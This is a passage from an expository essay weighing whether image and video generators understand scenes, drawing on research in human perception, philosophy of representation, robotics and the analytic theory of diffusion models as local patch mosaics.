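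Gröger and colleagues also found that some other similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring how much similarity remained. One widely used score compares all the similarities between items at once, and the correction reduced its correlation with the language networks' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to one another but not on the distances between them.

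*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), disputes that the agreement is only local. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and found that more capable networks shared more of these links. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, the agreement was weaker and increased less with capability. *From Plato to Aristotle*, by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), ranks criteria for agreement by strength, with the original claim at the top and the neighbour evidence for it near the bottom.

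This evidence supports a weaker claim than the prediction argument requires. Two networks could both group kitchens with kitchens and beaches with beaches without either representing how far a table is from the camera. Also, most of the vision networks in these studies were built to recognise or encode images, so the results apply to generators only by analogy.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement between networks cannot determine what their activity represents. In an example they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a pattern of activity occurs whenever a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in poor light. Correlation alone cannot determine whether the pattern means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". They think the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the pattern, so they recommend studying its causal role.

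### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take up this question of causal role for language models. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** is having a feature that unites the many appearances of one thing. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed its activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
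- **State-of-the-world understanding** is connecting features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track as facts change.
- **Principled understanding** is replacing many memorised cases with a compact mechanism that produces them all. Researchers have watched small networks memorise their training examples for a long time and then suddenly begin to answer new cases correctly, usually while becoming simpler inside.

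The top tier resembles a program moving from LOOK-UP to EQUATION during training. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence comes from language models, though, and does not show that image generators make the same move. They also find that the higher mechanisms do not replace the lower ones, so the same language model may use a compact rule for one task and memorised fragments or shallow correlations for another. They regard this mixture as one way such models differ from human thinking. If image generators are similar, it would be a mistake to give a single verdict on whether they understand scenes, because the answer could differ between shadows and hands.

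### Predicting well without keeping track of the scene

The main objection to the prediction argument is that a generator may predict very well without representing the state of the scene, meaning what is where and what has happened to it. In a broad review, *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) find this pattern in current systems, which make realistic pictures and follow detailed instructions but struggle with spatial reasoning, cause and effect, and keeping things consistent over time. They add that common tests overstate progress by giving too much weight to how good pictures look.

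A rough calculation shows why training might leave such a gap. Suppose a clip of 100 frames shows a ball that rolls behind a sofa and comes out for the last ten frames, and that the ball covers 1% of the picture. A generator that leaves the ball out of those ten frames gets about one pixel in a thousand wrong across the clip. If one clip in fifty contains an event like this, the error over the whole collection is about one pixel in 50,000. The error in training may be even smaller, because a diffusion model often receives noisy versions of all the frames together, and at low noise the ball is still visible in the last frames.

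Defenders can reply that training still favors keeping track of hidden objects even if doing so improves prediction only slightly. Models may learn this late and need a great deal of data, as they did for the higher rules in Favero and colleagues' artificial language. The gap would then be one of degree, even if nobody ever collected enough video to close it.

The reply depends on the network eventually reducing the last part of its error by representing the ball, but the network might instead do so by learning what usually emerges from behind sofas. The taxi-route system, with its impossible streets, is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

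Prediction can also recover only the facts about a scene that affect the images. A single picture cannot show whether Hokusai's mountain is real or a painted façade. A video taken while walking past could, because the trees would shift relative to a real mountain but not a painted one. The prediction argument is therefore stronger for generators trained on video from moving cameras than for those trained on single photographs.

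## The view that human seeing is itself learned statistics

People looking at the Hokusai print also have only a single picture, but nobody sees the mountain as a painted façade. One explanation is that mountains behind trees are common and mountain-shaped façades are rare. If that is the reason, human vision relies on how often things occur, much as a generator does. On this view, it is a mistake to contrast programs that have only learned regularities with people who simply see what is there.

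### Unconscious inference

In 1867 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz coined the term "unconscious inference" for the way people arrive at such impressions. The process is involuntary, and its conclusion feels like plain seeing. For example, people often see the smaller of two similar figures as farther away, without noticing that they inferred this from its size.

Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe Helmholtz as anticipating the modern Bayesian account, which takes its name from a rule of probability. On this account, seeing means working out which scene probably produced the image:

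P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

P(image | scene) is the probability that a given scene would produce this image, the kind of quantity a computer-graphics program can calculate. P(scene), called the prior, is how common such scenes are. ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each candidate scene given the image is the product of its two terms, divided by the sum of these products over all candidate scenes.

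A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose both fit the image equally well, bumps and dents are equally common, and light comes from above 80% of the time. The bump then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the dent has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives the bump a probability of 0.8, entirely because light usually comes from above.

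People tend to see such discs as bumps. In the experiments of *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, observers seemed to assume a light direction that was on average within about three degrees of straight overhead. The preference was broad, falling to half its peak about 35 degrees to either side.

Bumps and dents may not be equally likely to begin with, however. *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows* reports one experiment in which a preference for bumps completely overrode the assumption that light comes from above. The formula can produce this result. If 90% of such shapes are bumps, a disc that is bright at the bottom scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 as a bump lit from below and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 as a dent lit from above, so a bump is still more likely. But because changing the prior lets the formula fit either result, neither result is strong evidence for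 it. The account is convincing only where researchers measure the prior separately.

The disc also cannot show whether the visual system represents light, because a stored rule that brightness at the top means a bump would give the same answers, just as LOOK-UP can match a formula for the times in its table. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, found evidence against a fixed rule. A light source outside the picture influenced the shape people saw, even when something blocked its light from reaching the picture. The visual system apparently adjusts its assumption about light to the surroundings.

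Human vision may not assume the same light direction for every task, though. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021), in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, inferred the light direction people assume from two tasks. It was well to the left when people judged shape and almost directly overhead when they judged how light or dark a surface was. People may therefore have no single internal variable for light direction, and it would be unfair to require one in a generator before saying it has anything like human vision.

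A diffusion model's best guess depends on the same kind of probability. A generative model that learns its priors can also make mistakes that people make. The model in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) pulled its estimates towards the average, as people tend to, although its designers had not specified any priors.

A critic of generators can accept all this and still object that the regularities in the disc example concern light and solid shapes, not pixels. Yuille and Kersten's own examples support the objection. They describe illusions in which a carpet seems to fly because a dark region happens to be positioned like a shadow, and argue that these are hard to explain unless people are trying to estimate a three-dimensional scene. The Bayesian account shows that relying on probabilities is compatible with representing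 scenes. The early stages of vision are an easier place to test whether people also use simpler regularities.

### Edge detectors from ten photographs

Many cells in the first visual area of the cortex, V1, respond best to an edge of a certain width and tilt at a certain place. Physiologists call them simple cells. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that similar preferences can come from photographs alone. They took 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and had a program look for 192 small patterns from which it could rebuild every patch as a weighted sum:

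patch ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + ...

The program adjusted the patterns to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt patch plus a penalty for each weight a. Leaving out scaling constants, the penalty was log(1 + a²), which favours descriptions that use only a few patterns. For example, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of 1.41, which has the same sum of squares, has a penalty of 1.10.

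The patterns started out random, but after about 400,000 patches, most had become short edges, each with its own position, tilt and width. They were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the ratio for simple cells is about two. The program had received no labels or information about the brain. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that the result didn't explain why some simple cells prefer movement in one direction, or how cells at later stages respond.

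Thirty years later, Olshausen and others connected this work to diffusion models in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten and colleagues, 2026). The original program treated the patterns as independent, but in real images an edge usually continues into another edge. The new system adds a number for every pair of patterns that can make the two more or less likely to be active together. They trained it to remove noise from grey-scale photographs, which makes it mathematically a very simple diffusion model. It learned to link edges that lie roughly along the same line, much as connections within V1 link cells that prefer similar tilts. It removed noise far better than the version without links and almost as well as standard diffusion models.

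Yun and colleagues also gave an ordinary diffusion model trained on photographs an image of scattered short lines. A few of the lines were lined up to form a horizontal and a vertical contour, which people notice immediately. The model's output joined these lines into continuous contours.

This is good evidence that a diffusion model and the early visual system can arrive at the same regularity. The researchers took the idea of links from the brain but didn't set their strengths, so the model learned the pattern of links from the photographs. The result doesn't show that brains learn by removing noise, and it covers only contours, not objects or depth.

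### Different images that look the same

Local statistics also seem to describe what people fail to see. Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli studied this in 2011 using metamers, which are physically different stimuli that look the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because the eye has only three types of colour receptor.

Freeman and Simoncelli supposed that a middle stage of vision keeps only certain averages for each region of the visual field, such as how often edges of different tilts and widths occur together. The regions are tiny where the eye is pointing and grow in proportion to the distance from that point. The researchers calculated these averages for a photograph, then altered the pixels of random noise until its averages matched. Different starting noise gave different images. All of them looked like the original at the centre,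 but towards the edges the objects were mostly unrecognisable. In an image generated from a photograph of a fountain, a woman's face blended into the spray.

Four observers kept their eyes on the centre while two such images appeared for a fifth of a second each. A third image followed, and they had to say which of the two it matched. They could tell when the regions were large, but were reduced to guessing as the regions shrank to about half as wide as their distance from the centre of gaze. Ten degrees from the centre, such a region is nearly five degrees across, about the width of three fingers at arm's length. Cells in the second visual area of monkeys respond to regions of about this size. Doubling the viewing time, or pointing observers to where the images differed most, generally improved their scores but left the critical size about the same.

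A later study, *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited*, criticised the task for depending on memory and argued that a strong test should compare an altered image with a real scene. Two altered images might look alike simply because both look scrambled.

The experiment still suggests that at any moment people represent much of what is in front of them as something like local statistics. In that respect human vision resembles a generator as the critics describe it. But people move their eyes, and they see whatever they look at directly in far more detail. The metamer results don't explain how people combine several glances into a scene with objects in definite places.

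### Whether people simulate physics

People also see what is about to happen, and psychologists disagree about how. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games. It builds a rough three-dimensional model of the scene and runs it forward in small steps. Because people perceive positions only approximately, it repeats the simulation several times from slightly different starting points. If a tower falls in four runs out of five, the person judges that it will probably fall.

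To test this, Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked how likely each was to fall. They compared the answers with those of a physics program that shifted the blocks slightly at random and added light pushes. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the shifts and pushes, the program gave the physically correct answers, and the correlation fell to 0.64. People were right only 66% of the time. One tower was delicately balanced and would have stood, but both people and the program with random shifts rated it among the least stable. Shared mistakes like this are better evidence for the theory than shared correct answers, because any good method would produce the correct answers.

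The spread of people's answers suggested that each judgement used only three to seven runs. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, a program that took the weights into account had a correlation of 0.80 with people's judgements, compared with 0.63 for one that ignored them.

The main rival theory is that people use rules of thumb. Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, gives the example "If it's tall, it'll fall", which is quicker than a simulation but wrong more often. Battaglia and colleagues found that combinations of simple features, such as the blocks' heights and positions, predicted people's judgements less well than their program did, but they tested only a limited set of features. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Human Stability Judgments are Mimicked by Deep Nets*, reported that neural networks never trained to judge stability could imitate the human answers, so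 a much richer set of visual features may be enough.

Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), the first two of whom also criticize generators, argue in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physics. They cite an experiment in which a pendulum's string is cut in mid-swing. People asked to draw the weight's path did very badly, but people asked to place a bucket to catch it did much better. If one mental physics engine produced both answers, they should be about equally good. According to Ullman, simulation theorists' general reply to such findings is that the mistakes largely disappear when people see realistic moving scenes instead of sketches.

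*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people mistakenly rated two physical events happening together as more likely than one of those events. For example, someone might think "the ball hits the block and the block falls" is more likely than "the block falls". In any set of simulation runs, the block must fall at least as often as it falls after being hit, so estimating likelihood by counting runs could not produce this answer.

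Ullman says there is no strong consensus. Several recent theories combine the two approaches, including one proposed in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025), which notes that simulation alone doesn't fully explain people's behaviour in demanding or unfamiliar situations.

If people have a physics engine, they have something like EQUATION, with mass and position as variables that they can change in imagination. It would then be reasonable to ask whether video generators have anything similar, which Ullman regards as unclear. If people rely mostly on rules of thumb, they are closer to LOOK-UP than the critics' argument assumes. Marcus can consistently reject both the physics engine and the generators, since he thinks people have other kinds of knowledge about objects, but he can't then cite a general ability to simulate physics as what generators lack.

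### What infants expect

Even if adults use regularities to see, they may not have learned all of them from experience. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others think that infants have "core knowledge", which *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes as a set of early-emerging systems for domains such as objects, number and space. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* lists four of Spelke's principles for objects: objects move on continuous paths, cannot pass through one another, fall when nothing supports them, and do not change their motion abruptly.

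Most of the evidence comes from showing infants impossible events and measuring how long they look. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts a well-known experiment by the psychologist Renée Baillargeon. Infants aged three and a half months looked longer when a screen tilting like a drawbridge seemed to pass through a hidden object that should have stopped it. If infants begin with a concept of objects, their vision differs from a generator's from the start, because training gives a generator only images.

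An infant who is awake nine hours a day has been seeing things for about 950 hours by three and a half months, so the early ages don't rule out learning. Other measures suggest that the knowledge comes later or is fragile. Nine-month-olds who have found an object in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Searching also requires memory and control of movement, so failing at it doesn't prove that an infant lacks the expectation. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* used pupil size as its measure ("VoE" stands for violation of expectation, the method of showing impossible events).

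Spelke's own position is more moderate than the idea that infants are born with complete knowledge. In *Mind Games* (2017), Ullman, Spelke and colleagues say that young infants' understanding of physics is rich but incomplete and inaccurate, and that it develops considerably over the first years. They suggest that evolution could have supplied the general design of a physics engine.

Someone who thinks seeing is learned statistics could answer that inborn knowledge of objects would make what people represent different in kind from what generators represent only if no amount of images could lead a generator to represent objects too. A weaker answer is that evolution also responds to regularities, over millions of years, but this stretches the word "learned", since no individual did the learning.

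### The same photographs, different results

The similarity between how people and generators learn also has limited implications, because two systems can learn different things from the same images. Olshausen and Field, for example, also applied an older method, principal components analysis, to patches of natural scenes. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels to find patterns that account for as much of the variation as possible. The resulting patterns spread across the whole patch, and most of them looked nothing like the preferences of known cells in the cortex.

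More photographs would not have helped, because the method gives the same patterns for random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a photograph. It therefore cannot pick up the edges that distinguish a photograph from noise. So two programs that learned from natural scenes differed in kind because they had different learning objectives.

People and generators are also under different pressures. Training scores an image generator on the whole picture, but human vision, Yuille and Kersten suggest, evolved to save energy and to do the tasks that mattered to our ancestors. People can miss a gorilla in a room because they are attending to something else. *MAME*, a study of metamers, cites many findings that advanced neural networks respond differently from people, even though some of their processing stages resemble those of the visual system.

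Two systems that agree about the probabilities may still need to act differently if their goals differ. Suppose the shaded disc is on a path, and there is an 80% chance that it is a bump and a 20% chance that it is a hole. If all mistakes are equally bad for a system, it should treat the disc as a bump. For a walker, stepping into a hole may be ten times as bad as needlessly avoiding a bump. Treating the disc as a bump then gives an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for treating it as a hole, so the walker should avoid it. More photographs of discs would not remove this difference, since the two systems already agree on the odds.

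## The view that a correct internal model is still not perception

Suppose a generator represented everything about the path with the disc on it, including the depth of each surface, the position of the sun and whatever lies behind the next hedge. Some philosophers and psychologists would still deny that it sees the path. They think seeing also requires bodily action, a certain causal history or conscious experience, none of which an accurate model guarantees. If any of them is right, generators would differ in kind from people even if the prediction argument were correct.

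### A robot that plans with generated video

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes VERA, a system that uses a video generator to control a robot arm. The generator learned first from a large collection of general video, then from robot videos that did not include the commands used to move the robots.

VERA works in a loop. The generator takes the latest camera frames and an instruction, such as pushing a certain button, and produces a short clip of the arm doing it. A second network turns the clip into commands. For each pixel, it estimates how a small change in the commands would move whatever that pixel shows:

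movement of the pixel = J × change in the commands

J is a small table of numbers that the network computes from the image. Suppose one degree of turn at the shoulder moves a point on the gripper 4 pixels to the right, and one degree at the elbow moves it 3 pixels up. If the clip shows the point moving 8 pixels right and 3 up, the robot should turn its shoulder two degrees and its elbow one. The real system finds the commands that best fit all the pixels at once. The robot carries out only the first part of the clip, and then the generator makes a new clip from the new camera frames.

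On simple instructions, VERA succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 90% for DreamZero and 30% for π0.5. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) explains that DreamZero predicts future video and robot actions together. π0.5 turns images and words into actions. When VERA failed, its generated clip still consistently showed the task completed, and the error generally arose in converting the clip into commands. VERA did better than both rivals when the button was behind a wall and visible to only one of three cameras. VERA is a reasonable test case because its prediction of what should happen is often right even when the arm's movement is wrong.

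### Seeing as something an animal does

In Mace's summary, the American psychologist James Gibson held that perception is direct, with no images or representations in between, and that the information an animal needs is already in the world. The animal perceives by picking out what stays constant in the light that reaches it. For example, the legs of a chair span the same number of floor tiles whether the viewer is near or far. The New York Review of Books quotes the formula that perception is "an act, not a response". On this view even a perfect internal model would not be perception, and VERA, which acts on pictures it has generated, does something quite unlike seeing.

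O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, developed a related view in more detail. They start from the rules by which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. Some of these rules come from the eye and the body. The image on the retina expands when a person walks forwards and goes blank during a blink. Other rules come from objects. When the eye travels along a straight line, it keeps stimulating the same receptors, but the pattern changes when the eye moves off the line. This would hold even with the fibres of the optic nerve scrambled, so the brain could recognise straightness by this rule however it encoded the input.

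O'Regan and Noë hold that to see, an animal must explore its surroundings in a way that these rules govern and exercise its mastery of the rules. They illustrate mastery with a missile that tracks an aeroplane. If the missile turns left, the target's image shifts to the right, and the guidance system has to allow for this. A broken system may still record the image but can no longer use it properly.

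A generator that produces a clip from a prompt meets neither requirement, since it doesn't move. VERA comes closer because its table J gives the change in the image for each change in the commands. This is almost a literal statement of a sensorimotor rule, at least for the pixels that show the arm. If all the cameras are fixed, the robot never changes its own viewpoint, but mounting a camera on its wrist would solve that. O'Regan and Noë also allow that a machine could have visual awareness if it used its mastery for thought and planning, so their account gives no reason in principle to deny that such a robot sees. The difference they identify is one of kind for a generator on its own, but engineers could remove it by giving the generator a body to control.

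It isn't clear that actual movement is necessary, though. The observers in the metamer experiment saw the images without moving their eyes. O'Regan and Noë can answer, with an example from Donald MacKay, that seeing a bottle includes knowing how the view would change if the eyes moved up to the neck or down to the label. But if knowledge of possible movements is enough, a generator that has learned how views change as a camera moves may already have much of it. O'Regan and Noë add that the viewer must be using the knowledge now, and it is hard to say what that means when the eyes are still.

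Vittorio Gallese and Christian Keysers make a similar point in a commentary published with the article. Blind people using a light sensor that beeps or vibrates can feel that an object is in front of them even while the sensor is silent, so they must be relying on stored knowledge of where the object is. Gallese and Keysers call this a representation, though not a picture-like one, and suggest that it may be a model of the consequences of one's own movements. That is close to LeCun's definition of a world model. *Knowing What* makes the opposite criticism, that the account fails to explain practical knowledge without relying on representations. Both criticisms suggest that the account is less opposed to internal models than it first appears.

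### What makes a state about the world

Another argument is that a state inside a machine can match the world without being about it. The usual starting point is Searle (1980), *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle considers the suggestion that a computer would understand if it sat inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. He replies by imagining his Chinese Room, with himself in it, inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. Defenders of the computer say the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which he is only a part. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese.

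VERA is much like the robot Searle imagined, so on his argument it understands nothing, whatever its history. He thinks that brains understand because of their physical and chemical make-up, and that other materials might have the same power, just as some other chemistry might support photosynthesis. But he denies that running a program alone can produce understanding. He doesn't say which properties of the brain matter, so nobody can check a robot for them.

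Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, do think history matters. They say that on most theories, a state can be about something only if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no such function, so it can't be mistaken. Cells in V1 carry information about edges, and evolution kept them because they do. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and if a cell fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error.

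Photographs and videos easily provide the first relation, so the doubt is about function. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. This network would be a video generator with sound and bodily movement added. They argue that the connections it learns between sight, sound and movement would not by themselves make its states about the world. If training penalises only wrong pixels, one could say that the only function of a state matching depth is to predict pixels.

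They answer that training can supply the missing function. When people rate a chatbot's answers for truthfulness and further training follows the ratings, some internal states survive because they help the chatbot get facts right. In a 2026 blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in domains with strict rules. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may track the board because this improves its predictions. Similarly, if training preserved a state because it helped predict shadows from the lamp's position, that state's function might be to track the lamp. But photographs are much less orderly than board games, so this is an extrapolation.

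The blog post also argues that connecting a language model to a robot's body gives it no new power to represent things, because what its internal states represent depends on why they survived training. VERA's generator never trained on commands or on whether the arm succeeded, so by this standard the arm adds nothing to what its states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such arrangements with models whose training combines perception, action and success, and they cite the series that includes π0.5. Yet π0.5 did worst of the three systems on the simple tasks, often acting on the wrong object. Their account can accommodate this, since a state can have the job of tracking something and still often get it wrong, just as prey animals frequently react to predators that aren't there. A system can therefore have either a suitable training history or an accurate model without the other.

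If a state must have the right history to represent anything, then a generator assembled by chance with exactly the same weights as a trained one would draw the same pictures, but its states would represent nothing. People who find this hard to accept may prefer to treat history as evidence of what a state does, rather than as part of what makes it a representation.

Others think Coelho Mollo and Millière ask for too little. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, points out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers, such as those that hold a temperature steady, to guide successful behaviour. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the connection between a representation and the thing it represents is the kind of grounding that matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states about the world doesn't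 entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

### Whether seeing requires experience

According to O'Regan and Noë, most philosophers agree that seeing something involves having an experience of it that feels a certain way. If this is part of what "seeing" means, a system without experience does not see, however well it represents the scene. But it might still measure distances, predict where a ball will reappear and find a button behind a wall, and we could not tell from its success at these tasks whether it had any experience.

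Whether understanding requires consciousness is more contested, partly because philosophers disagree about what consciousness is. O'Regan and Noë describe a driver who, while talking to a friend, adjusts her steering to the traffic without noticing that the car ahead is red. She becomes aware of the colour when she thinks about it, mentions it or uses it in a decision. They think this kind of availability accounts for nearly everything about what seeing is like and comes in degrees. On their view, a machine that could use what it sees in thinking and planning would not lack any further ingredient of consciousness.

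Searle treats both understanding and consciousness as products of the brain's causal powers, so he would not accept availability as a substitute. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold the narrower view that a state can represent something in a system with no consciousness. Someone who accepts this view can count accurate, usable representations as understanding or require experience as well. The choice depends on whether "understanding" means an ability or a conscious state, and learning more about the system's abilities won't settle that.

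VERA plans with what its cameras record, so on O'Regan and Noë's account it might be slightly aware of the button it is reaching for. For someone who thinks experience is something more than this, it doesn't matter whether VERA succeeds 60% or 100% of the time. This makes the experience argument very hard to refute, but also of little use for comparing generators.

### The domino computer

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) doubt that having a world model amounts to understanding, for reasons that do not depend on bodies, history or experience. One of their cases, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling, so that signals can travel round the network repeatedly. To test whether a number is prime, a person lines up that many dominoes at the input and tips the first one. The network then tries possible divisors. A row called the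 divisor stretch falls if one of them divides the number exactly, and the prime stretch falls if none does.

Suppose the number is 641, and an onlooker asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. Someone with a model of every domino can correctly answer that its neighbour never fell, nor did the neighbour's neighbour, and so on back to the input. The better answer is that 641 is prime. No whole number from 2 to 25 divides it, and there is no need to try larger ones because 26 × 26 is more than 641. Gupta and Pruthi argue that no amount of tracking dominoes would provide this second explanation.

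One could reply that "641 is prime" should be one of the states the model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi object that if any abstraction can be a state, nothing could count against the claim that understanding consists in having a world model, and all of the explanation would come from the states. This is a fair objection to the general claim, but it has less force against a claim about one network, because researchers could look for an internal variable corresponding to primality and fail to find it.

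If VERA were asked to make the divisor stretch fall, it could use a perfect generator to produce a clip of the run with 640 dominoes, in which the stretch falls, and then take one domino away. A person who knows about primes would also take one away, but without simulating anything, because 640 is even, and would know that adding one works too. The robot gets the right result but has to run the simulation again for each new number.

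However, the example concerns understanding more than seeing, since a child who has never heard of prime numbers can still see the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi deliberately chose cases that favour their argument, and their other cases concern mathematical proofs and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. They set aside video generators as "world models" in a different sense of the term, and they do not deny that AI systems could come to understand. Their argument is a good reason not to infer full human understanding from a correct model of a scene, but it gives no reason to think that a person looking at a mug has something that such a model lacks.

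### Where the four views part

The four views disagree about how much generators rely on local patterns. Critics think that joining familiar patches accounts for most of what a generator draws, while those who stress prediction expect a good generator to use evidence from the whole picture. The views also disagree about whether the network contains variables such as depth and light, and whether it uses them when it draws. Those who regard human seeing as learned statistics also ask whether models and people rely on the same evidence, since both can identify an object correctly from different cues. Experiments can help answer these questions, but they help much less with whether perception requires action, history or experience. For example, someone could accept that a generator places every shadow correctly using an internal variable for the lamp, and still deny that it sees the lamp.

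## How much of a generated image short-range correlations explain

For some small diffusion models, researchers can directly test how much of an image comes from joining familiar patches, because a formula predicts much of the output without a trained network. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) derived the formula in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* by working out what a network would draw if it made the best possible predictions but based each one only on nearby pixels.

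### A perfect predictor copies

If nothing limits a network except its finite collection of training images, the best guess under squared error is an average of those images and no others:

best guess = w₁ × image 1 + w₂ × image 2 + ...

wᵢ ∝ exp[−Dᵢ / (2(1 − t)²)]

The weight wᵢ is the probability that the noisy picture came from training image i, and the weights add up to 1. The mismatch Dᵢ is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the noisy picture and image i multiplied by t, as in the mixing. The exponential gives images with larger mismatches smaller weights, and dividing by (1 − t)² makes the mismatch matter more when there is less noise. If image B's mismatch is 2 larger than image A's, A's weight is about 5 times B's at t = 0.2 and about 70 billion times B's at t = 0.8.

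Kamb and Ganguli use square-root weights in the mixture and write the formula as the direction in which each pixel should move, but the idea is the same.

Each step of generation moves the picture slightly towards the training images with the largest weights, so it resembles them more and their weights rise further. Soon one training image has practically all the weight, and the process ends at a copy of it. A network that did its training task perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training images.

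Trained generators occasionally reproduce training images, but most of their pictures are new, so they must miss the best guess in some systematic way. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) contrast generators with programs that learn to label photographs, which can memorise their training examples and still label new photographs well. A generator that has memorised all its examples can only copy them.

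### The best guess from a small window

Kamb and Ganguli looked to the design of convolutional networks to explain the systematic error. These networks compute each number from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer and apply the same calculation at every position. So the prediction for a pixel depends only on a window around it, and the network has no direct information about where in the picture that window lies.

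If only the first restriction applies, each pixel q has its own weights:

best guess for q = w₁(q) × (pixel q of image 1) + w₂(q) × (pixel q of image 2) + ...

wᵢ(q) ∝ exp[−Dᵢ(q) / (2(1 − t)²)]

Dᵢ(q) adds up the mismatch only inside the window around q. In the earlier example of the sunlit and shaded walls, a hundred noisy pixels at t = 0.2 typically gave odds of 90 to 1 on the correct wall. A nine-pixel window typically gives 1.5 to 1, and in about a third of such windows the wrong wall comes out as more likely. So one part of a picture can match one training image while a distant part matches another.

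Adding the second restriction extends the sum to every window-sized patch in every training image, so a patch from the top of one photograph can appear at the bottom of the new picture. With the second restriction but no window, the network could draw only shifted copies of its training images.

Most convolutional networks pad the picture with zeros, which reveal when a window is near the edge. A third version of the formula accounts for this by matching edge windows only with edge patches.

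Kamb and Ganguli also proved that, if the generation process converges, each pixel in the finished image has exactly the colour of the central pixel of a training patch, the available patch that most closely resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

### Two training images and a majority rule

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect predictor could draw only those two. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the only training patches are a black square and a white square. Each pixel therefore has to be black or white, and it must match the majority colour of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, counting itself, because that is the colour of the closest patch.

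A vertical black stripe one pixel wide breaks this rule, because each of its pixels has three black pixels and six white ones in its neighbourhood. A stripe two pixels wide is stable, because each of its pixels has six black and three white, and each white pixel beside it has six white and three black.

On an 8-by-8 grid whose opposite edges join up, there are 256 ways to give each column a single colour. The rule allows those in which every band is at least two columns wide:

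- 2 plain pictures, which are the training images.
- 40 pictures with one black and one white band, since the black band can have any of five widths (2 to 6) and start at any of eight columns.
- 4 pictures with four bands, each two columns wide.

Six bands would need twelve columns, so the total is 46, and the network saw two of these in training. The rule also allows some shapes that aren't stripes. A 4-by-4 black square on white with its corners removed is stable, but a solid black square is not, because each corner pixel has only four black pixels in its neighbourhood. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the size of the grid.

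The example shows that a generator can draw many new pictures with no information about structure larger than its window, so novelty alone is poor evidence that it has learned about scenes. It also shows a difference in kind, because a network with a fixed 3-by-3 window would miss the one long-range fact about the training images, that each has a single colour throughout, even after training on a million copies of each.

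### Tests on trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and faces (CelebA). They gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. Their measure, r², is 1 when the two pictures are identical and 0 when the formula's picture matches the network's no better than a uniform image of the right average brightness would.

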